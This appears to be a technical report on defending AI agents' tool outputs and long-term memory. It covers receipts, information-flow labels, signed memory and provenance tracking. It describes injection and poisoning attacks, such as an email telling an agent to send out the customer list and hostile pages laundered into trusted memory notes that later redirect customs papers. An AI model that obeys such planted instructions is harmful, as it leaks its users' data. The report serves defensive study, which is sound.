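A content pin works when the right answer never changes. A tool that converts 20 kilograms to pounds should return the same result every time, so a program can rerun the calculation and compare. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) uses such replays to check results from autonomous agents whose individual tool calls the application can't observe. Hashing also suits fixed records, such as a courier's invoice of 3 March, which should never change because the courier would correct a mistake with a new document.

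Saved outputs are useful for audits. If the firm wants to know why its agent chose a particular service, it can give the agent the saved quotations again instead of requesting new ones, and use the hashes to check that nobody has edited them. Ouyang and Hou (2026) did something similar in *MemLineage* when they tested a defence for agent memory. Their main tests used scripted behaviour instead of a live model, and an automatic check confirmed that each rerun produced identical bytes. For tests with a hosted model, they kept logs instead.

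### The server and its program

Pinning a server's key lets the agent confirm which server it has reached, but it doesn't give the firm proof of what the server sent that it could show an auditor. Both ends of an ordinary encrypted connection hold the same session keys, so either could have invented the transcript. In *VET Your Agent*, Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) tested Web Proofs, in which a notary vouches that a transcript came from a named server. The server needs no changes, and the overhead was typically less than three times that of a direct call. The method assumes that the server behaves correctly, so if a bank's server returned a wrong balance, the proof would still be valid.

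A trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor, can show which program produced an output. The processor hashes the program's initial code and data to get a measurement *m*, then signs it with a key tied to the hardware. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes adding a second hash to the signed data, *d* = H(*x*, *r*), where *x* is the input and *r* is the output. Anyone who verifies the signature, recognises *m* and recomputes *d* knows that this program turned *x* into *r*.

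Recognising *m* is the hard part. *They don't care about this* (2026), a study of whether outsiders can rebuild TEE programs, notes that most users lack the expertise to audit the source code and compile it to obtain a reference measurement. If the firm records the first measurement it receives, it is again relying on trust on first use.

Knowing which program ran also doesn't show that the program is safe. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) built a validly signed tool for reading text from images. Hidden code in the tool kept data from earlier calls and added it to the tool's next request to a server it was permitted to use. MCPGuard-Dynamic, a defence from Meta that limits where tools can send data, blocked a direct transfer to an unlisted server in all three trials but missed the hidden leak in all three.

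### The format and range

An MCP tool can declare an output schema, which lists the fields of its result and their types. The Model Context Protocol specification requires servers to follow a declared schema and recommends that clients check the results. For the courier's quotation tool, the schema could require a price between £0 and £500, a delivery date, and one of three service names. A client that checks the results would then reject a price of £9,000 or an extra paragraph.

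A wrong price of £45 would pass schema validation, and so would an instruction in any free-text field. The specification's weather example has number fields for temperature and humidity but a text field for conditions. The specification also recommends that tools repeat structured results as plain text for older clients. The schema doesn't cover that copy, so a client should give the model only the fields it has checked.

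### Signed receipts

A receipt links a request *q* to a reply *r*. The simplest kind is a signature over H(*q*), H(*r*) and the time *t*. Someone who has saved the request and the reply can recompute both hashes and check them against the receipt. If each request includes something unique, such as a random number, an old reply can't pass as the answer to a new request.

What a receipt proves depends on who signs it. In Basu's NabaOS, the application running the agent signs receipts with a secret key that the model never sees. This catches a model that reports a tool call it never made or misstates a result. In a test on 1,800 simulated answers, two-thirds of them with an inserted error, NabaOS detected 94.2% of invented tool calls and 87.6% of wrong counts. But whoever controls the application can forge these receipts. The signature in Basu's published layout also doesn't cover the separate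 field for the number of results, so a careful checker would recount them from the saved output.

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that the service the agent calls should sign instead. In his protocol, Sello, a call works as follows:

1. The service carries out the request and records the hashes of the input and output, the outcome and the time.
2. It encrypts the record so that only the agent's owner can read it, and signs the result.
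3. It publishes the receipt in a public transparency log.
4. The owner finds the receipt in the log, verifies the signature, decrypts the record and compares the hashes with the saved data.

Neither the agent nor the company hosting it can forge such a receipt without the service's key. The log also dates each entry, so someone who steals that key can't insert a receipt that appears to predate the theft. Creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds of processor time. But a dishonest service can still sign a false record, and the log can omit receipts when the owner searches it. Sello signs with Ed25519, so it may need a new signature scheme after the December 2026 findings.

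The larger obstacle is that services have little reason to issue receipts. Figuera reported in May 2026 that no service had adopted Sello. *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026), an Internet-Draft from July, proposes a format in which agents produce the receipts and callers can add their own signature. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) doesn't define signed results, and no finished or accepted proposal on its website in October 2026 mentioned them in its title.

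### A hostile message from a genuine server

Suppose the firm's manager asks the agent to summarise the morning's email and send the summary to the depot. An attacker has sent the firm's public address an email that looks like a delivery query but includes an instruction to send the customer list to an outside address. The firm uses every check described above, and its mail server also authenticates senders' domains.

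| Check | Why the message passes |
|---|---|
| Server's key | The agent has reached the firm's real mail server |
| Program's measurement | The server is running the mail program the firm expects |
| Output format | The sender, date and subject are well formed, and the body is text |
| Signed receipt | The server did return this message in reply to this request |
| Sender's domain | The attacker sent the message from a domain they own |

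Every check passes because the mail server has correctly returned the messages people sent, including the attacker's. The injection then reaches the model along with the genuine mail.

Ouyang and Hou tested a signature-only defence on six banking cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants injections in simulated work tasks. Without any defence, the standard attack succeeded in only one case because the model resisted the others. When the researchers deliberately made the setup more vulnerable, attacks succeeded in all six cases, and adding signatures stopped none of them.

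### Labelling outputs by source

Information-flow control limits what data can influence after it arrives. The program running the agent labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted according to its source. If it combines two pieces, the result is trusted only if both were. Before a sensitive action, such as a payment or an outgoing email, the program checks the labels and blocks the action if untrusted data could have influenced the decision.

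Applied to an ordinary agent, this rule blocks too much. Once the model has read one email, everything it does next carries the untrusted label, and it can't even send the manager's summary. FIDES, a system that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, developed at Microsoft, hides untrusted text from the model that plans the work. For the manager's request, it would go like this:

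1. The program fetches the emails, stores each untrusted body under a variable name, and shows the planning model only the names.
2. The planning model asks a second model, which has no tools, to summarise the stored text. The program stores the summary under another name, also labelled U.
3. The planning model tells the program to send the stored summary to the depot. The program allows this because the recipient came from the manager's request. The rule for this tool requires a trusted recipient but accepts an untrusted message body.

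The attacker can still spoil the summary, for example by getting the second model to leave it empty. But the planning model can't follow the attacker's instruction, because that instruction never reaches it.

Sometimes the agent has to act on what an email contains. Suppose the manager also wants it to rebook a delivery if a customer asks for a later date. FIDES can restrict the second model to a yes or no answer, which carries one bit, or to one of *k* listed options, which carries at most log₂ *k* bits. That is far too little to hold an instruction, so the firm might let the answer decide whether the agent rebooks. An attacker can still cause a false "yes", so the firm should do this only for actions where a mistake would do little harm.

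### What the protection costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They found that 152 attacks succeeded without any defence and none succeeded with FIDES and its rules switched on. When they switched the rules off but kept the variables that hide text from the model, 21 attacks succeeded because the model could still read the hidden text.

The table shows the percentage of the users' tasks that each agent completed when there was no attack.

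| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack messages | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

FIDES completed 16 to 46 percentage points fewer tasks than an unprotected agent. Some of this loss came from the model's mistakes with variables, and a better model reduced it. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Both models are old, so the loss is probably smaller now. Other losses come from the design. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, such as paying a bill, and the rules block this because a label can't distinguish a real bill from a forged one.

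The count of zero successful attacks also depends on how the researchers assigned the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so their labels could not miss the benchmark's attacks. A firm has to label fields without knowing where an attack will come from. AgentDojo's scoring counted three successes against FIDES with its rules on, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and concluded that none was a real success.

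CaMeL, another system from 2025, makes the plan before any untrusted text arrives. One model reads the user's request and writes a short program that lists the tool calls. A second model, which has no tools, processes the data. The software that runs the program tracks where each value came from and checks the firm's rules before each call. Tool outputs can affect which branch of the program runs, but they can't add a step. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all of AgentDojo's injections with comparable task performance.

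CaMeL's protection can fail when agents pass work to each other. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. They planted an instruction in the applicant database. The coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. The researchers propose sending instructions and data between agents separately. On their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with this separation. Separating them made the agents less useful, but only modestly with the strongest models.

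Later work tries to make labels less restrictive. A cautious program marks an output as untrusted if any input was untrusted, even one that had no effect on the output. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs affected an output and drops the labels of the others, so a wrong estimate could remove a label that matters. None of the 34 attack calls in its test got through, but with so few trials the true rate of successful attacks could be as high as about 8%. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a design in which a helper agent can keep using tools after reading untrusted data, within limits that the labels set.

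Labels can also be wrong from the start if the program assumes that a reply depends only on the current request. Aun and colleagues showed that a tool can return data it kept from an earlier call, and that CaMeL then labelled confidential data as public. They propose running each call in fresh copies of the tool, which receive only data the destination may see. With this method they detected no leak in 153 attack runs, whereas the other defences they tested leaked in 5.9% to 74.5% of runs. A label can also disappear when the agent saves its own summary to memory.

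### What first-use trust adds

A program has to know where data came from to label it by source, and trust on first use can help with that. An impostor who arrives after the first connection can't get the courier's label without the courier's private key, but an impostor present at the first connection gets the label and keeps it.

Pinning a source lets the firm check that it is still dealing with the same source, but not whether the content is trustworthy. After five years with the same mail server, the firm can be confident that today's messages come from that server, but a stranger may have written them. The firm therefore has to choose a trust label for each field, whatever it has pinned. It might let the courier's quoted price decide a booking up to a spending limit, because the courier sets its own prices. It might trust an email's arrival time, which the mail server records, but it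 should label the body untrusted, even when the message comes from the manager's address, since someone may have taken over the account.

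## Can signatures and hashes protect an agent's memory?

An agent's memory outlasts the session that produced it, and the agent writes most of it itself. Source labels like those FIDES attaches to tool outputs disappear once the agent saves a summary, so memory needs its own protection. Signing each entry stops outsiders from adding or editing entries in the store, but many attacks instead lead the agent to write the bad entry itself.

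### How an agent writes and recalls memories

*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, describes an agent's memory with two functions. *Mₜ* is the memory store after session *t*, *xₜ* is the user's request in that session, and *rₜ* is the record of everything that happened during the session, including what the tools returned.

- Before the session, the program retrieves *cₜ* = *R*(*Mₜ₋₁*, *xₜ*), the stored entries that seem relevant to the request.
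- After the session, it updates the store to *Mₜ* = *U*(*Mₜ₋₁*, *rₜ*), where *U* may extract facts, link them or merge them with older entries.

For the firm's agent, a typical cycle looks like this:

1. The agent reads the courier's rates page and books a parcel.
2. When the session ends, a language model condenses the record into short notes, such as the one about sending parcels above 20 kilograms by road.
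3. The program indexes the notes by their embeddings, as it does with passages from documents.
4. A week later the manager asks the agent to send a 25-kilogram parcel. The program puts the *k* notes closest to the request in the model's context.

*rₜ* contains the tool results, so an attacker who controls one result can influence what the agent stores. In *MemoryDojo*, attackers change only tool results. Sharma (2026) adds in *SMSR* that separating data from instructions doesn't work well here, because the model treats retrieved memories as examples to follow. According to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), writing and retrieving more memories helps agents with long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities to attack.

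### Who writes the bad entry

AgentPoison, MINJA and MemoryGraft are three attacks that recur in this literature. They differ in who writes the bad entry, which determines whether a signature can help.

| Attack | Who writes the bad entry | How the attacker arranges it |
|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison (2024) | the attacker | plants entries in the store that surface when a request contains a trigger phrase |
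| MINJA (2025) | the agent | sends ordinary-looking requests that lead the agent to save faulty reasoning |
| MemoryGraft (2025) | the agent | supplies a harmless-looking file that leads the agent to save false records of past successes |
| Trojan Hippo (2026) | the agent | plants a dormant instruction through a single tool call, which later sends data out |

Sharma reports that one AgentPoison entry among 23,000 was enough for 62% of attacks to succeed. MINJA got its entries into memory about 98% of the time. In MemoryGraft, 10 poisoned entries in a store of 110 made up 48% of what the agent retrieved.

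*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) argues that attacks requiring access to the memory store or the agent are impractical, because the attacker would need the user's credentials. This objection is weaker when many users share one store, as in MINJA, where any user's requests can affect everyone else. But it suggests that attacks on a single user's agent are more likely to come through web pages and other tool results. In the Zombie Agents attack, for example, a malicious page leads an agent searching the web to store instructions that change its behaviour when it retrieves them.

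More attacks of this kind appeared in 2026. MemMorph changes which tool the agent picks by disguising records as technical facts, and a "conversational Trojan" installs a hidden trigger through ordinary dialogue. Louck (2026) rebuilt four attacks in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* and ran them against eight models without a defence. Trojan Hippo succeeded 78% of the time, MemoryGraft 41%, MemMorph 27% and the conversational Trojan 7%.

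### Signing a memory entry

Sharma's SMSR, short for Signed Memory with Smoothed Retrieval, signs entries with HMAC, a hash that also takes a secret key as input. Only someone who holds the key can compute the result, called a tag. If *K* is the key, the tag on an entry is

*tag* = HMAC_*K*(*content* ‖ *session* ‖ *time*),

where ‖ means joining the pieces end to end. The firm's agent would use it as follows:

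1. The agent proposes a note about 20-kilogram parcels at the end of Monday's session.
2. A signing service, which holds *K* and runs apart from the memory store, computes the tag from the note's text, the session's identifier and the time.
3. The program stores the note with its tag.
4. When the manager makes a request, the program recomputes the tag of each stored note and discards any note whose tag doesn't match. It searches only the rest.

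An intruder who breaks into the database and changes "20" to "2", or adds a new note, can't compute a matching tag without *K*, so the agent never sees the altered or added note. Sharma tested this on 15 invented questions about company policy. Entries that an attacker inserted directly into the database produced the attacker's answer 93–100% of the time without a defence and never with tags. A filter for suspicious words and unusual text only reduced the rate to 87–100%.

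Unlike checking a signature in SSH or a web certificate, checking an HMAC tag requires the same secret key that made it, so anyone who can check tags can also forge them. HMAC uses no public key, so Valsorda's concern about elliptic curves doesn't apply. Replacing *K* invalidates every older tag. Sharma suggests replacing it every 30 to 90 days and accepts that the agent then loses its earlier memories.

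The tag shows that an entry came through the agent's own writing process. If a legitimate user of a shared agent leads it to save a false policy, the signing service tags the false policy like any other note. When tags were the only defence, such entries still succeeded 93–100% of the time.

### Outvoting a bad entry

SMSR's second part deals with entries that have valid tags. The program retrieves the *m* closest entries, draws *k* of them at random, and has the model answer from those alone. It repeats this several times, and another model groups the answers by meaning and picks the majority answer.

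With 20 candidates, of which one is bad, and 5 notes per draw, the bad note appears in a draw with probability 5/20, or 25%. If the program makes five draws, the attacker needs the bad note in at least three of them. The chance of that is

10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ ≈ 10.4%.

In 450 trials the attack succeeded 8.0% of the time. The limit rises quickly with the number of bad notes, to 40% for two and 68% for three. The attack also works better against a small store. With only ten genuine notes in the store, one bad note succeeded 37.8% of the time and three succeeded 92.7% of the time.

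Sharma also tested poisoned entries that the agent itself wrote after ordinary requests from an attacker. The full system cut successful attacks from 65.3% to 5.3%. All these entries had valid tags, so the reduction came from the sampling.

The method requires ten model calls per question instead of one, and accuracy on harmless questions fell from 90% to 85%. The loss could be larger for an agent that stores each fact only once, because by the same arithmetic, a true note that appears once among 20 candidates would appear in most of the draws only 10.4% of the time. The voting also depends on a model that can separate correct answers from malicious ones, which is easier in a test where each question has a known answer.

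### Laundering through a summary

When an agent saves a summary of an untrusted page, it can remove the only sign that the content was untrusted. Researchers call this laundering. Suppose the firm's agent looks up export rules and reads an untrusted page that tells exporters to send copies of their customs papers to a certain address. If the agent saves this in a summary, the summary may not show that the instruction came from an untrusted page.

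1. The program labels the page untrusted while the agent is reading it.
2. At the end of the session, the agent condenses what it learned and saves a note that describes sending the copies as part of the firm's export procedure.
3. The signing service tags the note, since the agent really did write it.
4. Three weeks later the manager asks the agent to arrange an export. The program retrieves the note, the tag verifies, and the agent sends the firm's customs papers to the attacker.

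The failure happened when the agent wrote the note from the page, and hashing the page or the note doesn't check that step. A content pin on the page wouldn't help, because the page may never have changed. A hash of the note would still match, because nobody has edited the note since the agent saved it.

In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had models write memories from hostile web pages, emails and tool results, without telling them to track sources. On cases from AgentDojo, 96–100% of the resulting memories presented outside content as the user's own history, an established workflow or something like a confirmation. The models were fairly small, with up to 14 billion parameters, so stronger models may do better.

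Summarising also defeats filters that look for hostile text. In one set of cases, memories written by the largest of these models led to the attacker's action 93% of the time, with or without a prompt filter. The summaries no longer contained the wording the filter looked for, but they still described the action.

### MemLineage

Ouyang and Hou designed MemLineage to keep the connection between a memory and its sources. It has four main parts.

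**Signed entries.** In MemLineage, every writer, such as the user, the agent or a tool, has its own key pair. The writer signs each entry along with its time, its trust level and a list of the entries it came from. The program discards an entry if the signature is invalid or the writer's key is unknown. The signatures use Ed25519, so MemLineage may need another scheme after the December 2026 findings.

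MemLineage records every memory entry in an append-only log, built as a tree of hashes like those in Certificate Transparency. Deleting an entry adds a marker to the log and leaves the original record in place. But the log's root is stored on the machine that runs the agent, so the firm has to trust that machine. It can't check the log against what other people see, as website owners can with a certificate log.

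**Weighted links to parents.** When the agent writes an entry, MemLineage links it to the entries and documents then in the model's context. Each link gets a weight *w* between 0 and 1 for how strongly the parent influenced the new entry. Trust levels run from 0 for the user's own statements to 3 for outside content. An entry takes the worst level among the parents whose weight exceeds a threshold *τ*:

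trust(*c*) = max { trust(*p*) : *w*(*p*, *c*) > *τ* }.

Suppose a note about exports draws on the manager's message (level 0, weight 0.8) and the hostile page (level 3, weight 0.4). With *τ* = 0.3, both parents count and the note gets level 3. With *τ* = 0.5, only the manager's message counts, so the note gets level 0 even though it also draws on the hostile page.

Before a sensitive action, such as sending money, email or files, a gate checks the labels of the memories that supplied the action's details. Rules for each tool state which sources may supply which detail. For example, a bill from a trusted source may supply a payment's recipient, but a web page may not. The gate can refuse the action, ask the user, or replace an untrusted value with a trusted one. The agent can still use untrusted memories to answer questions.

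### Testing MemLineage

Ouyang and Hou's main test runs scripted attacks in a fixed harness, so it shows which kinds of attack each defence covers but not how often those attacks would succeed against a real agent.

| Attack | No defence | Signatures only | Full MemLineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker plants entries under an unknown key | succeeds | fails | fails |
| The agent saves the attacker's false experience under its own key | succeeds | succeeds | fails |
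| The hostile content reaches memory only through the agent's summaries | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

In the banking test on a deliberately vulnerable agent, signatures alone had stopped none of the six attacks, while the full MemLineage stopped all six. The agent completed two of the six users' tasks with no defence, and the same number when the gate refused the payments. When the gate instead replaced the attacker's details with those from a trusted bill, the agent completed four.

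In a smaller live test, a model summarised a hostile document in one session and recalled only the summary in the next. Without a defence, one model took the attacker's action in 5 of 20 trials and another in 2 of 10. With MemLineage, neither model took it, though ten trials are too few to rule out a fairly high attack success rate.

The harness results use the simplest weighting, which gives every parent a weight of 1. This loses no labels, but it also marks a harmless note as untrusted if the agent had an untrusted page in view while writing it. MemLineage can instead use a second model to estimate each parent's influence, which marks fewer harmless notes as untrusted but can miss a harmful parent.

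This weakness grows when the agent summarises its own summaries. Ouyang and Hou modelled a judge that gives the first link a weight of 0.9 and each later link 70% of the previous link's weight, so the *k*th link has weight *wₖ* = 0.9 × 0.7^(*k*−1). The untrusted label survives only while every weight stays above the threshold.

| Summaries since the hostile page | Weight of the last link | *τ* = 0.1 | *τ* = 0.3 | *τ* = 0.5 |
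|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | label kept | label kept | label kept |
| 2 | 0.63 | label kept | label kept | label kept |
| 3 | 0.44 | label kept | label kept | label lost |
| 4 | 0.31 | label kept | label kept | label lost |
| 5 | 0.22 | label kept | label lost | label lost |

A threshold that works for one summary can therefore fail after several. The 70% figure is assumed rather than measured from a real judge, so the table illustrates the problem but doesn't show how soon it would appear in practice.

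MemLineage labels an entry trusted when no parent's weight exceeds the threshold. An attacker can exploit this by getting the agent to save a note without recording its source, or by surrounding the hostile text with trusted material so that its weight drops. In one scripted case with a threshold of 0.3, the entry was labeled trusted when the outside page it came from had a weight of 0.20, but not when the weight was 0.50. A stricter setting refuses sensitive actions that depend on a memory with no recorded parent, but it also blocks a reminder the user dictated unless the user confirms it.

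### Binding authority to an entry's origin

In Louck's June 2026 design, TMA-NM, the program running the agent records which channel each item arrived through and decides at that moment what the item may do, without judging how much influence each parent had. Something the user typed, or a result from an approved tool, may trigger an action. A note the agent wrote from its own work may inform an answer. Outside content may not trigger anything, and neither may anything derived from it, however the agent rewords it.

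This rule addresses three ways of laundering an entry:

- The agent summarises a hostile page. The summary inherits the page's lack of authority.
- A trusted tool repeats the attacker's text. The output counts as untrusted if any of the tool's inputs were.
- The attacker plants several pages that agree with each other. The program counts only trusted sources, and treats two that depend on the same provider as one.

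The firm still sometimes has to act on outside information, such as a supplier's new bank account. TMA-NM allows this if two independent trusted sources, such as the firm's supplier register and the bank, confirm the value. Otherwise the user has to approve the action once, and the approval covers only that tool, value and amount.

Louck compared the design with stand-ins for other kinds of defence on eight models. Each percentage is the share of attacks that led the agent to take a harmful action.

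| Defence | Poison planted directly | Poison laundered first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Judging whether the text looks trustworthy | 0% | 68% |
| Following links to parents | 0% | 47% |
| Labels that last for one session only | 84% | 68% |
| Authority bound to origin | 0% | 0% |

The third row measures a simpler program that Louck wrote as a stand-in for MemLineage. The program trusts an entry when its link to the hostile source is missing. MemLineage's simplest setting would keep that link if the agent saved its summary straight after reading the page, but it has the same weakness when a link gets lost. A stricter version that refused entries without a clear link stopped all the laundered summaries, but it let through 74% of the repeated tool outputs and blocked every legitimate action whose source was unclear.

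Louck also used a computer to prove, for a small model of memory with three slots and two sessions, that any defence relying on an entry's text or on breakable links always allows some attack. The origin-bound rule was safe in all 3,270 states the model could reach.

The rule depends on correct origin labels. If the firm put its mail server on the list of tools whose output may trigger actions, a stranger's email could start a payment. An attacker who takes over one trusted source can't confirm a false value, but an attacker with two independent sources succeeded 67% of the time. Requiring three sources stopped that attack. Louck's design also lets the agent repeat an untrusted memory in an answer, so a false statement can still mislead the user.

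Xu and colleagues apply a similar rule to each claim in a memory separately. If a note combines the manager's preferred delivery day with an address from a web page, the day gets the manager's authority and the address gets only the page's. The program that makes the decision reads labels that the platform recorded, so an attacker gains nothing by writing "confirmed by the user" in the text.

### False statements without instructions

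*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested how much false answers stored in memory reduce accuracy when the memory contains no hostile instructions. The test used LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about a user's long chat history. For each of 120 questions, a model wrote three short chats that stated a wrong fact, such as that a user with 20 playlists had 15. These 360 entries made up 1.2% of the store, and accuracy fell from 85% to 30%.

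A program that screened every entry before storage rejected none of the 360 false statements, though it had caught 83% of one standard set of injected instructions. False entries look like true ones, so a screener would need the correct answer in advance to tell them apart. *MemPoison* (2026), a benchmark covering several kinds of attack, also found that checks made when entries are written are much less effective once attacks go beyond simple corruption.

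Since screening couldn't stop the false chats, Karunanidhi tried ranking them lower. The memory system adds a bonus for trusted sources to each entry's similarity to the question. The user's own chats had a trust value of 0.7 and the false ones 0. If *w_s* is the weight on similarity and *w_t* the weight on trust, a false entry still ranks above a genuine one when its lead in similarity exceeds

0.7 × *w_t* / *w_s*.

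With the system's default weights of 0.15 for trust and 0.60 for similarity, the trust bonus can offset a similarity lead of up to 0.175. The false chats repeated the wording of the questions, which gave them a lead of 0.32, so the bonus had no measurable effect. Raising the trust weight to 0.35 and lowering the similarity weight to 0.45 increased the lead the bonus could offset to 0.544, and accuracy under attack rose from 30% to 47.5%.

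But the wider margin also shut out true information from untrusted sources. In a second store with no false chats, Karunanidhi labelled the chats containing the right answers untrusted. Accuracy fell from 86% to 4% because the system retrieved none of those chats. At the firm, an agent with these settings might ignore every delivery instruction that arrived only by email. Karunanidhi suggests limiting the share of retrieved entries that can come from untrusted sources instead of lowering their scores, but hasn't tested this.

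### What the protection costs the user

In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Motwani (2026) measured the downside of letting an agent act on a memory only when the memory's source allows it. Six current models each acted as a back-office assistant for 60 simulated sessions, with 150 planted items designed to change payments or send data to the wrong place. Motwani compared an undefended agent, one whose model could see a source label on each memory, and one where the surrounding program also enforced the labels.

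| Model | No defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Four of the models were nearly safe once they could see the labels. A firm can't rely on this, because it may not know how its model treats labels, and an update could change that. The 5% for Llama came entirely from confirmation requests that the simulated user wrongly approved. Motwani assumed the user would approve one bad request in ten. When the user approved half of them, the figure rose to 15%.

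With enforcement on and no attacker present, every model completed 86% of requests correctly without involving the user, compared with 89–100% without the defense. Fifteen of the facts that the agents needed had arrived only in outside documents, and the agent had to ask the user one question or get one confirmation the first time it needed each of them. After that, it remembered the fact as the user's own statement. A firm whose suppliers rarely change would therefore get fewer of these requests than one that deals with new suppliers every day.

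Showing the labels without enforcing them hurt the careful models' performance more. Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 75% of requests without asking, and Gemini 3.8 Flash 70%. When the program merged the user's answer with an outside note on the same subject, the merged entry became untrusted and later expired, so the agent asked again. Of Gemini's 155 questions to the user, 80 were about something the user had already said. Keeping trusted and untrusted entries separate during merging solved this.

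The simulated user always knew the right answer, but a real manager might copy the account number from the same forged email. Motwani's attacks also used fixed wording that didn't adapt to the defence, so a determined attacker might do better against the undefended and label-only agents.

### Should the earliest claim win?

Trust on first use, applied literally to memory, would accept the first claim about a subject and reject later claims that contradict it. The table compares this rule with keeping the newest claim, and with letting the user's own statements outrank outside ones, as in Motwani's enforced version. The claims in the table are about the bank account for paying the courier.

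| What happens | Earliest claim wins | Newest claim wins | User outranks outside sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager gives the real number, then a forged email gives another | real number | forged number | real number |
| A forged email gives a number, then the manager gives the real one | forged number | real number | real number |
| A forged email gives a number and nobody else mentions it | forged number | forged number | asks the manager before paying |
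| The manager gives a number and later corrects it | old number | new number | new number |
| The manager gives a number, then the courier really changes it by email | old number | new number | old number until the manager updates it |

The earliest-claim rule protects anything that a trustworthy person has already settled. On every other subject, it accepts the first claim anyone writes and, if that claim is wrong, rejects any later correction. Under this rule, the manager's correction in the second row looks the same as an attack on the stored number.

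An attacker can also make the first entry more easily in an agent's memory than in SSH. Planting a false SSH key requires intercepting a user's first connection to a particular server, while an attacker writing to memory can choose any subject it doesn't yet cover. One email could supply account numbers for a dozen suppliers that the manager has never discussed with the agent, and under the rule the agent would accept them all.

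Some of Motwani's planted items contradicted a detail the user had already given, and others supplied one the user had never mentioned. Without a defence, the items that supplied a new detail worked more often on five of the six models.

| Model | Contradicts the user | Fills a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 82% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 42% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 20% | 72% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 22% | 62% |
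| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 44% |

The undefended agent kept the newest claim, so this isn't a direct test of the earliest-claim rule. That rule would probably have blocked most of the contradictions, since the user had spoken first. But it would have accepted the items that filled gaps and then rejected the user's later corrections to them.

Memory also lacks the clear names that make first-use trust workable elsewhere. An SSH client looks up one server name and compares one key, but an agent has to decide whether "the courier's account" and "where to send delivery payments" are the same subject. If it misses the match, an attacker can reword the subject and get a second claim accepted, much as a new key type once made a known SSH server look new.

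The rule is safer if the firm controls the first entry. The manager could enter the account numbers of all current suppliers before the agent reads any outside email, just as an administrator can install host keys before anyone connects. If a later claim disagrees with an entry, the agent should ask the manager about it and show both numbers and their sources. When a new supplier first emails, someone would still need to confirm the account by another route, such as a telephone number that didn't come from the email.

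## What happens when the first copy was already bad?

A pin can keep a bad first copy in place, as happened for more than three years with the fake BoltDB module. A small model shows when pinning is still the better choice.

### How much exposure a pin saves

Suppose, using invented figures, that the courier's tool definition turns bad on 1 day in 1,000 and the courier repairs it after 3 days. The current copy is then bad about 0.3% of the time.

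Two firms use the tool for a year. One always takes the latest copy, and the other pins the copy it finds on a random day and never checks it again.

- **Always latest.** The firm expects 365 × 0.003 ≈ 1.1 bad days. Its chance of meeting at least one bad copy is 1 − 0.999³⁶⁵ ≈ 31%.
- **Pinned.** The firm has a 0.3% chance of pinning a bad copy, and then the whole year is bad. It also expects 0.003 × 365 ≈ 1.1 bad days.

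Among 1,000 firms of each kind, about 310 of those taking the latest copy would use a bad copy for a few days, and about 3 of those that pinned would use one for a year. The average number of days on a bad copy is the same, so the better choice depends on how the harm grows over time. If a bad copy used for *d* days does harm *L*(*d*), the expected harm is about 0.365 × *L*(3) for a firm that takes the latest copy and 0.003 × *L*(365) for a firm that pins.

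| How the harm grows | Always latest | Pinned |
|---|---|---|
| All at first contact, costing 1 in total | 0.37 | 0.003 |
| 1 for every bad day | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1 on the first bad day, 2 on the second, and so on | 2.2 | 200 |

Malware that steals passwords belongs in the top row, because it needs to run only once. Pinning cuts expected harm there by a factor of more than 100. An inflated price that costs the firm a little on each parcel belongs in the middle row, where pinning has no benefit on average. A false statement in an agent's memory may belong in the bottom row, because each day the agent can write more notes that rely on it.

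The model includes only sabotage. A pinned copy also misses ordinary fixes and goes out of date, so pinning does more harm than each row shows.

### Inspection, delay and withdrawal

The firm that pins can change its odds by checking the copy first, or by withdrawing the pin later.

| What the firm does | Chance of pinning a bad copy | Expected bad days |
|---|---|---|
| Pins once and never revisits | 0.3% | 1.1 |
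| Pins whatever copy is current each month, unread | 3.5% over the year | 1.1 |
| Has a reviewer who catches 80% of bad copies read it first | 0.06% | 0.22 |
| Waits a day and pins only if the courier hasn't replaced the copy | 0.2% | 0.73 |
| Waits three days and does the same | 0% | 0 |
| Pins at once and withdraws a bad pin after three days | 0.3% | 0.009 |

Replacing the pin every month doesn't reduce the average time an agent spends using a bad copy, because each unread copy is as likely to be bad as the last. Over a year, the agent is more likely to use a bad copy at some point, but each one stays in use for only a month.

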